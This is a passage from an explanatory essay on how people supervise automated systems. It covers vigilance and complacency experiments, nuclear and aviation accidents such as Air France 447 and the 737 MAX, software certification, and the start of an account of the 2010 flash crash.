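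Three Mile Island supports only part of her paper. The operators were alert and attentive during those two hours, but this didn't help because the readings misled them. Norman (1989) argued that the trouble with automation was poor feedback to the people using it, not too much automation. Better feedback would have solved most of the problem in this control room, but it wouldn't by itself preserve a skill that operators never use.

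### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied Three Mile Island for Kemeny's commission, doubted that any such improvement would be enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he sorted systems by two properties. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't see or quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can isolate it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, and a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow placed nuclear plants high on both scales and argued that serious accidents in such systems are "normal", meaning they follow from the system's structure even if they are rare.

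In Simon's terms, the parts of a complex system interact too strongly for a supervisor to ignore the detail. There are also too many possible combinations of failures for anyone to examine them all in advance. A plant with 1,000 components has about 500,000 pairs that might fail together and 166 million groups of three, though most of these are harmless. Safety devices don't necessarily help, because each one adds its own parts and interactions.

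Perrow also argued that complex systems need people close to the problem who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need immediate, prescribed responses from the centre. He thought no organisation could do both well, and he concluded that the world should abandon nuclear power.

His main example, Three Mile Island, is the weakest part of his case. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio built by the same company, Babcock & Wilcox. The pressuriser level rose and the operators cut back the emergency water, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, and since the reactor had been running at only 9% power, little harm followed. Nobody needed to foresee 166 million combinations to anticipate this one, because it had already happened. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then urged the company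 to give operators clearer instructions, but these hadn't reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins later used such warnings to argue that it wasn't a normal accident.

Researchers at Berkeley also disputed his claim about organisations. From the mid-1980s they studied aircraft carriers, where commanders plan flying operations centrally but even a junior sailor on deck may stop a landing that looks unsafe. So an organisation can have strict routines and still let the people closest to a problem interrupt the routine.

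The record since 1984 is partly evidence against both Perrow and Bainbridge. American reactors produced less than 60% of their possible output in 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. There has not been another meltdown at an American reactor. In oil refineries and chemical works as well as nuclear stations, a generation of operators who never ran an older plant by hand has since worked and retired. If automation always eroded operators' ability to supervise it as badly as Bainbridge's paper might suggest, these plants should have got worse as the operators with manual experience retired.

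However, this record can't prove that meltdowns are as rare as regulators want. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without a meltdown, so statisticians can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 4,500, or one in 1,500 reactor-years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for serious core damage is one in 10,000 reactor-years. Elsewhere, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 did far more harm than Three Mile Island.

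The operators behind the good record also did more than watch. Bainbridge predicted that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might need the greatest investment in operator training. Nuclear companies made that investment. American reactor operators commonly train for about one week in every five or six, much of it in a full-scale copy of their own control room, where instructors can simulate failures such as a relief valve sticking open.

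## Experiments on people who supervise automation, 1948 to 2025

The good record of American reactor crews can't show how much their training contributed, because no company runs a comparable plant with untrained crews. Experiments can compare groups that differ in only one respect. But most of the participants were students, and most of the tasks were far simpler than running a reactor.

### Watching for a rare signal

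During the Second World War, radar observers on British aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more and more signals as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he published his first results in 1948.

Mackworth had servicemen watch a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in small steps, one per second, and report whenever it jumped two steps at once. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives the rate as about 12 double steps per half-hour, or about 48 among the some 7,200 movements in a two-hour session. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies. Many later experiments found a similar decline.

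A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, points out that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Telling staff to concentrate harder after a missed alarm will therefore probably not help.

Researchers still disagree about what gets worse. Signal detection theory assumes that every movement of the pointer leaves an impression of some strength. Double steps leave stronger impressions on average, but the two kinds overlap, so the watcher needs a threshold above which to report one. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

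$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{signal}} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a watcher reports 84% of the double steps and gives a false alarm on 1% of the other movements, which makes $d'$ about 3.3. If the threshold rises by about a third of a standard deviation, detections fall to 74% and false alarms to 0.4%. If the threshold stays the same and $d'$ falls to about 3.0, detections also fall to 74%, but false alarms stay at 1%. Only the false alarms distinguish the two explanations, and many experiments had very few of them.

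In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that the threshold rose, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. The 2025 review describes recent doubts about the loss of sensitivity. It also raises the simpler possibility that people sometimes stop paying attention to the display.

When signals are rare, it can be reasonable to require stronger evidence before reporting one, because most doubtful impressions turn out to be nothing. But this also means missing more real signals. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. So watching a machine gets harder as the machine becomes more reliable, and the same may be true of approving an AI agent's requests when most of them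 are harmless.

But the half-hour limit that Bainbridge took from the early experiments doesn't always hold. Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, though the participants missed many signals throughout. Control-room operators also have alarms, colleagues and other work, which Mackworth deliberately left out.

### When automation is usually right

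Most supervisors have other work to do while the automation runs, so they must decide how often to check it. Complacency is reduced checking of automation that has usually been right. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested for complacency in two experiments with 40 people and a simple flight simulator.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with 24 adults. Each participant kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, while software monitored four gauges. Each 10-minute block included 16 gauge faults. The software corrected most of them, but when it missed one, the participant had 10 seconds to notice and press a key. The software missed two faults per block for some participants and seven for others, and it alternated between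 the two rates for a further group.

Participants started at a similar level. Those with the alternating software were soon catching more than 80% of the missed faults, while those with steady software continued to do badly. When the software stopped correcting faults for the last 20 minutes, the people who had used steady software improved but still didn't catch up. The researchers were somewhat surprised that people checked steady software poorly whether it missed two faults or seven. With so few people in each group, though, they could easily have overlooked a moderate difference.

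The word "complacency" seems unfair to the participants because it suggests a fault of character. The researchers had told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel because software would handle the gauges. In the groups where the software missed two faults per block, participants had something to catch for only 20 seconds out of 600. To be sure of catching both faults, they would have had to look at the gauges at least 60 times.

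The other experiment in the 1993 paper supports this more charitable reading. When people had only the gauges to watch, they detected the faults the software missed very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability was steady. Competition for their attention therefore seems to have been the main reason they missed faults when they had other tasks. Giving supervisors nothing else to do might solve that problem, but over a long shift it would bring back the decline in vigilance that Mackworth found.

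Even the better software missed one fault in eight, and few companies would install software that unreliable. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that people might also check poorly when software is 99% reliable, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Taking over after a failure

A supervisor who notices a failure may still have to take back direct control, which is called takeover. Before Bainbridge published her paper, Wickens and Kessel found that people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic controller.

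In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how people take over when automation fails. Students did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. Some students had full control, some had none, and others had levels in between. Then the expert system failed, and the students had to decide for themselves. Those who had used full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that these students had received information passively, without having to use it.

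This was a short laboratory task with no other work competing for attention, and the measured harm was a delay. A few extra seconds matter much more in an aircraft than in a boiler house. Not every period of automation causes a problem, either. In another experiment from the 1992 report, 24 young adults completed four cycles of 10 minutes by hand, 10 minutes with one task automated and 10 minutes by hand again. Their performance didn't suffer significantly when they returned to manual control.

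*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, reported mixed effects. People recovered poorly after a failure when automation had been carrying out actions for them, but automating the choice of action seemed to improve their awareness of the situation. Because results vary this much, it helps to look at many experiments together.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The original papers rarely reported how large an effect was, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is essentially

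$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the expected order} - \text{pairs in the reverse order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The value is +1 if the measure always rises with more automation, and −1 if it always falls. Three degrees of automation give three pairs to compare, so if the measure rises in two pairs and falls in one, the value is +0.33.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ as automation increases |
|---|---|---|
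| Performance while automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to improve performance in normal running and worsen it after a failure. The improvement in normal running is much more consistent than the other results. Five of the nine experiments on failures found a harmful effect. Two of the three strongest effects came from experiments by members of Onnasch's team, and the third came from Endsley and Kiris's experiment.

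Onnasch and colleagues also reported that trouble seemed most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, for example from showing that a pump was overheating to recommending the spare. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average for performance after a failure was −0.90. But the individual results suggest that only two of the six measured performance after a failure, the same two by members of the team. The boundary is plausible, since people who choose actions have to keep thinking about the situation, but −0.90 is very weak evidence for a general rule.

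Most of the 18 experiments used students, and none trained participants by showing them failures beforehand. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in complex work. They later tested licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear control room and didn't find the trade-off between performance in routine running and performance during failures. Expertise may protect people, or a real control room may give operators more ways to stay informed.

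Research on partly automated cars has also produced mixed results. Vasta and Biondi (2025) explain in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, while others didn't.

### Losing skills

Most of the takeover experiments lasted hours or less, too short for anyone to forget how to do a job. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots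 who let their minds wander while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

This suggests that Bainbridge was right to worry about what operators know, but that physical skills may last longer than she expected. However, these pilots had not taken the same tests earlier in their careers, so the study can't show how much any skill had declined.

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. The two groups also flew different types of aircraft, which could explain part of the gap.

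The most widely discussed medical result comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*). The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the video while a doctor examines a patient's bowel. After its introduction, the doctors used it for some examinations but not others.

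Budzyń and colleagues compared only the examinations that doctors did without AI. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Such a fall would be serious if it came from lost skill, because doctors who miss adenomas lose the chance to prevent some cancers. But the study had no comparison centre without AI, so other changes at the same time could have contributed. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Detection *with* AI was 25.3%, also below the earlier rate of 28.4%, although randomised trials have usually found that such software raises detection. That difference could be chance,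 but it could also mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas.

Three months also seems a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 of these examinations to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something. If so, they might recover quickly once they work without it, but nobody in this study tested that.

### How many machines one person can supervise

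Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple formula for a person with several robots to look after. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the person needs to set it going again. The number of robots that one person can handle, called the fan-out, is

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

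While one robot works alone, a period called its neglect time, the supervisor can attend to as many others as fit into that time. If each robot can run alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, the fan-out, or the number of robots one person can supervise, is $9/1 + 1 = 10$, where the added 1 counts the first robot. The supervisor spends a minute on each robot in turn and returns to the first just as its 9 minutes run out.

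That works only if the machines take turns perfectly. Suppose the same two times are averages, with individual times varying randomly (exponentially, in the standard queueing model). Requests then sometimes overlap, and machines have to wait:

| Machines | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for attention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 31 seconds |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes |
| 15 | 98% | 5 minutes 18 seconds |

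With ten machines, the supervisor is idle for a sixth of the time, yet a machine that needs help waits two minutes on average. A cleaning robot can wait that long, but a drone running out of fuel may not be able to.

Averages also don't show what happens when one event affects every machine. If a network fault leaves all ten needing help at once, the last waits nine minutes. If none can safely wait more than two minutes, the supervisor reaches only three in time. People who help driverless cars remotely can face the same problem when a power cut stops many cars at once.

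The formula also leaves out the time spent switching between machines. If the supervisor needs 30 seconds to remember what a machine was doing, the interaction time becomes a minute and a half and the fan-out drops from 10 to 7. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added waiting time to the formula, including the time before an operator notices that a vehicle needs help. A machine that fails without alerting the supervisor could wait a long time, especially if the supervisor has learned that it usually doesn't need attention.

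### What helps

People seem to supervise a process better if they have first controlled it themselves. In an experiment that Kessel and Wickens published in 1982, people who had practised controlling a system by hand later detected its failures better as monitors. Practising detection also helps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who train with frequent signals continue to do better when the signals become rare. Fisk and Schneider found that detection did not decline over time once several hundred trials had made it automatic.

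Letting trainees experience the automation's failures also helps. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some participants to wrong diagnoses from an automated aid during training, and only told the others that it could be wrong. The first group was later less complacent and checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, but some participants still followed a wrong diagnosis.

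Displays can make signals easier to notice by making them stronger, making them last longer (up to about four seconds) or combining sound and picture. A display can also show how close the automation is to its limits. Seppelt and Lee (2007), in *Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible*, gave drivers in a simulator a continuous graphic of how the system was responding to the car ahead. When the system could no longer handle the situation, these drivers took over more promptly than those without the graphic. A chart of the valve position gives the operator of the scaled heating coil the same kind of information. A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found no overall effect of displays, but it included too few experiments to rule one out.

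Designers can also improve monitoring by changing the supervisor's job. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports that people responded faster in a monitoring task under partial than under full automation. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) gave an automated task back to people for 10 minutes and found that they detected more of the automation's failures after it resumed. This supports Bainbridge's suggestion of regular manual control.

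To keep a supervisor alert without making the automation less reliable, an employer can add harmless test faults. Airport X-ray machines do this by inserting pictures of weapons into images of real bags and telling the screener afterwards. The screener gets more signals and immediate feedback, both of which improved detection in laboratory studies. The airport can also track how many threats its screeners miss, but only for the kinds of weapon that someone thought to include.

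## Aircraft whose pilots command computers, 1980 to 2020

Airline pilots have far more training than the students in most of these experiments. Airliners also record what the automation did and how the crew responded, so after an accident investigators can compare what a lower layer was doing with what the pilots at the top could see of it.

### The layers of an airliner

The first passenger jets had dials and simple autopilots. From 1980, manufacturers replaced the dials with screens and added a flight management computer, which works out how to fly a route. The Airbus A320 of 1988 added fly-by-wire, in which the pilot's side-stick sends electrical signals to computers that move the control surfaces on the wings and tail.

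On an Airbus A330 in cruise, commands pass down through four layers:

| Layer | What it does | What the pilots see |
|---|---|---|
| Flight management | Turns the route into targets for heading, altitude and speed | The route on a map and pages of figures |
| Autopilot and autothrust | Turn the targets into orders for pitch, roll and thrust | The names of the active modes, at the top of the main display |
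| Flight-control computers | Turn orders from the autopilot or side-stick into positions for the control surfaces | Very little, unless the computers switch to different rules |
| Actuators | Move the surfaces | A diagram, if the crew call it up |

This is cascade control again, with each layer setting targets for a faster layer below it. The side-stick stays still while the autopilot flies, but on Boeing's fly-by-wire 777, motors move the pilots' control columns to match the autopilot's commands, so a pilot can feel what it is doing.

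The flight-control computers also limit what the pilots can do. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, explains that under the A330's usual rules, called normal law, the computers restrict pitch, bank, speed and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Normal law prevents this even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

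### The accident record

The best argument for this layering is how rarely modern airliners crash. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) sorts jets into four generations and gives ten-year averages. The earliest jets had 2.45 fatal accidents per million flights around 1981, and the second generation, with better autopilots, had 1.11 around 2008. In 2025 the rate was 0.14 for the third generation, which has screens and flight management computers, and 0.04 (one fatal accident in 25 million flights) for the fourth, which has fly-by-wire.

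The early figures come from a time with poorer training and equipment of every kind, so automation can't explain the whole decline. Airbus also credits regulation, safety culture and crew resource management, which teaches crews to share information and use one another's knowledge.

Comparing the third and fourth generations over the same ten years is fairer, though older aircraft may also fly for poorer airlines. Airbus has an interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. It counts the Boeing 737 MAX as third generation and leaves out the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025, because investigators had not yet settled the cause. Including that crash would raise the fourth-generation average by less than 0.01.

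The types of accident give better evidence of what the computers contributed. Airbus' *Accident Rates* puts the rate of loss-of-control accidents 91% lower in the fourth generation than in the third, and lists no fatal one for the fourth generation in the past decade. The limits in normal law are meant to prevent this kind of accident. Between the second and third generations, the biggest gain was an 87% drop in crashes where a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground. Airbus attributes that drop to navigation displays and terrain warnings as well as flight management computers, so a good part of the improvement came from giving pilots better information.

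### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 was flying at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles when its outermost right engine lost power. The left engines then pulled the nose to the right. The rudder is the proper remedy, but this autopilot controlled only the ailerons and spoilers on the wings. It compensated by turning the control wheel further and further to the left. NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the American accident investigators, gives these figures from the flight recorder:

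| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:05 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (the autopilot's limit) | about 3° left |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

For more than a minute, the bank hardly changed while the autopilot used up the control available to it, much as the heating coil stayed near its target temperature while the valve opened fully. The captain's attitude display showed the wings level or nearly level, and the heading drifted only about four degrees in three minutes. The wheel in front of him was turning, but he was watching the falling airspeed, his hands weren't on the wheel, and pilots don't regularly check it.

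The captain disconnected the autopilot at 10:14:50 to lower the nose faster. By then the aircraft was banked 64 degrees, and over the next few seconds the wheel returned to centre, which removed the remaining correction. The aircraft rolled onto its back and fell more than 30,000 feet. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the clouds and he could see the horizon. Large parts of the horizontal tail had broken off, but only two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

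The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, and that over-reliance on the autopilot contributed. It added that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. The captain could have avoided his mistake, since his training manual told him to apply rudder and disengage the autopilot after an engine failure, and the same engine had lost power on two earlier flights without any such upset. But the autopilot did not give him the warning he most needed, that it was approaching its limit.

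### Losing track of the mode

An autopilot has many modes, and the same setting can mean different things depending on the mode. On the early A320, pilots used one knob to choose either an angle of descent or a rate of descent. The display read −3.3 for an angle of 3.3 degrees and −33 for a rate of 3,300 feet per minute. At 160 knots, a path of 3.3 degrees loses only about 930 feet per minute, so a pilot who meant to set that angle but was in the rate mode would descend about three and a half times as fast as intended.

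In January 1992 an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg descended at about 3,300 feet per minute into a mountain, and 87 people died. The French investigators couldn't establish what the crew had done, but considered confusion between two of the autopilot's descent modes a likely explanation. Airbus later changed the display to show the descent rate in four digits.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this problem, known as mode confusion, in the 1990s. For *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994), they gave 20 airline pilots tasks in a Boeing 737 simulator. The pilots had few problems with routine work. Most of their difficulties arose in unusual, time-critical situations, when they lost track of the active mode or didn't know how the system would behave in it.

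In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Sarter and Woods explained why such errors had become harder to avoid. In simple equipment, the mode changes only when somebody changes it. A flight management system also changes modes on its own, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or gets close to a protected limit. A pilot who remembers every button he pressed can therefore still be wrong about the mode. The system shows the new mode only as a short abbreviation on a busy display.

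Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens later recorded the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), they reported that pilots checked speed and altitude much more than the mode display. Pilots often missed automatic mode changes, and some who looked at the new mode's name didn't understand what it implied.

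Checking speed and altitude is sensible because they show what the aircraft is doing, and the accident record suggests that crews usually catch a wrong mode in time. But a pilot who checks only these won't notice a wrong mode until the aircraft starts to depart from the plan. The pilot then has plenty of time to correct it in cruise, but very little on an approach among mountains.

### Air France 447

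The A330's flight-control computers need the airspeed, which they calculate from the air pressure in three probes. Normally they use the middle of the three values. If one value differs too much from the others, the computers discard it and average the remaining two. If those two also differ too much, the computers discard both and switch to alternate law, a set of rules with fewer protections.

This voting works well against a single bad probe, but it can't identify the true speed when the same weather blocks several. On 1 June 2009, Air France 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board when ice crystals blocked its probes. The electronic flight controls reacted as designed, according to Flight Safety Foundation. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust, and the aircraft went into alternate law, a control mode without the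 usual protection against a stall. The captain had left to rest about ten minutes earlier, so the two copilots had to fly by hand, at night and in turbulence.

According to the BEA, such blockages generally last a minute or two, and the left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The pilots needed only to hold the existing pitch and thrust, which does not require an airspeed reading. This would have kept the aircraft close to its previous speed until the readings returned.

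Instead, the pilot flying raised the nose to about 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, it left the range in which it could fly safely less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

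The crew did get warnings. The other copilot said "we've lost the speeds" within 11 seconds and noticed the change to alternate law. A stall warning later sounded continuously for 54 seconds. But the cockpit had no direct display of the angle of attack, and the stall warning could stop while the plane was still deeply stalled. Its designers had assumed that angle-of-attack readings were unreliable at very low speeds, so the warning stopped when all three measured speeds fell below 60 knots. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back on. To a crew who didn't understand what was happening, lowering the nose seemed to cause the stall warning.

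AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the BEA's list of causes, which includes the inconsistent speeds and "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". The BEA lists a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed for all three pilots during the 2008–2009 training season, so AVweb's summary is too broad in stating that neither copilot had training in flying with questionable airspeeds.

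Like the operators at Three Mile Island, these pilots misread the situation and so made it worse. The A330 gave them control immediately, without the half-hour that some nuclear plants give their operators. China Airlines 006 had the opposite problem. Its autopilot kept flying until it could no longer control the aircraft, and it gave no warning. A better handover would warn the crew early and keep the aircraft stable while they work out what has happened.

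### The two 737 MAX crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at high angles of attack. Boeing compensated with an automatic function called MCAS. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack got too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It stopped if the pilots countered it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but it could start again five seconds after they released them.

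The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. Lowering the nose reduced the true angle, but the false reading stayed high, so MCAS kept pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer, who corrected less strongly. According to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, the aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

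The crew saw the effects of the bad sensor but not that it was the cause. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the displays showed that the left and right speed and altitude readings disagreed. An alert for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors didn't work on this aircraft. The flight manual and pilot training didn't mention MCAS, the system that was moving the stabiliser.

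The same fault had appeared on the aircraft's previous flight. That crew cut power to the stabiliser motor with two switches and landed safely in Jakarta. But their report left out both the shaking column and their use of the switches, so the next crew didn't learn about either.

Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, then told pilots how to use the switches. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on the software.

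On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* gives the death toll as 157. This Ethiopian Airlines crew did cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, but the plane was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the stabiliser's hand wheel against the force of the air. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

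The previous Lion Air crew survived this fault, but one success in three flights is very poor evidence that airline crews would usually manage it. Some commentators blamed the crews' flying skills, but Boeing had relied on crews to handle it. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* describes how Boeing followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, and didn't examine repeated false activations. Indonesia's investigators called these assumptions incorrect.

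Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and stay off if they disagree. It can now act only once each time the angle gets too high, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. Regulators required pilots to train for it in a simulator.

### Certifying the layers that pilots don't watch

Pilots can't inspect flight software, so manufacturers have to satisfy regulators that it is safe before an aircraft enters service. The main standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. It sets the amount of checking by how much harm a failure could do:

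| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | Each condition's own effect on every decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major, such as much more work for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | The requirements only |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

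A simplified version of the MCAS rule is to push the nose down if the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the angle of attack is high. These three conditions have eight combinations, but level A requires only four tests. In one test all three conditions are true, and in each of the others a different one is false. Together the tests show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For many level A objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must also check it.

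Level A also covers the compiler's output. A compiler can add machine instructions that correspond to no line of the source code, such as a check that a position in a list exists. Tests based on the source code may never run these instructions, so developers have to trace the machine code back to the source and separately verify any instructions they cannot trace.

Airbus also gives the A330's primary and secondary flight-control computers different hardware and software, so one programming mistake is less likely to disable them all.

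These methods mainly establish that a program meets its requirements, but the requirements can be wrong. In October 2008 the flight-control computers of a Qantas A330 twice pushed the nose down in cruise, seriously injuring 12 people. Australian investigators found that one unit had sent angle-of-attack data containing false spikes. The computers' method of filtering out spikes failed when two came 1.2 seconds apart, a pattern the designers hadn't anticipated. The investigators knew of no other such case in 28 million flight hours, so the software was very reliable. But more tests against the same requirements would probably not have found the gap.

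The simplified MCAS rule would likewise pass all four tests while the sensor was 21 degrees out. The assessment of how much harm a false activation could do should have caught that problem. Boeing classified a false activation as "major" in normal flight because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct it. American rules don't allow any single fault to cause a catastrophic failure, so classifying it as "catastrophic" would have ruled out a function that relied on one sensor.

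The reasoning was therefore circular. Pilots supposedly didn't need to know about MCAS because engineers had judged it safe, but the engineers had judged it safe partly because they assumed pilots would correct its failures.

The FAA was also supervising from the top. It lets approved employees of a manufacturer do much of the certification work on its behalf, because it has too few specialists to do it all. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. An international panel of regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

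Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. The FAA must also approve each of the manufacturer's employees who act on its behalf, and managers who put improper pressure on those employees can face penalties.

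The act also barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying a new airliner without a modern system for alerting the crew to faults and helping them decide what to deal with first. Two more versions of the 737 MAX were not going to be certified in time. In December 2022 Congress exempted them, on condition that Boeing add another check on the angle-of-attack sensors and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning.

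## Markets, cloud services and driverless cars, 2010 to 2025

A 737 MAX crew had only minutes to work out what MCAS was doing, but MCAS was one program that moved one part of the tail. In electronic trading and cloud computing, many programs respond to one another, and a fault can do most of its harm before anyone finds the cause.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate American futures and share trading, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It begins with a fund manager who wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4 billion. E-Minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index.

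The fund manager was the supervisor. Below the manager was a selling program, and below that were the exchange's computers, which matched the program's orders with buyers. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

Selling in proportion to volume is sensible if heavy volume means there are plenty of buyers. But much of that afternoon's volume came from high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 p.m., they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, because they were buying and reselling the same contracts.

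A simple model shows why this was dangerous. Suppose there would be $B$ contracts of trading a minute without the selling program, and each contract that it sells leads to $m$ contracts of trading as other programs pass it on. The volume in minute $t$ is then

$$V_t = B + 0.09\,m\,V_{t-1}$$

With $m = 5$, volume settles at about $1.8B$. Once $m$ exceeds about 11, volume grows every minute, and the program sells faster and faster. The model leaves out price, which the selling program also ignored.

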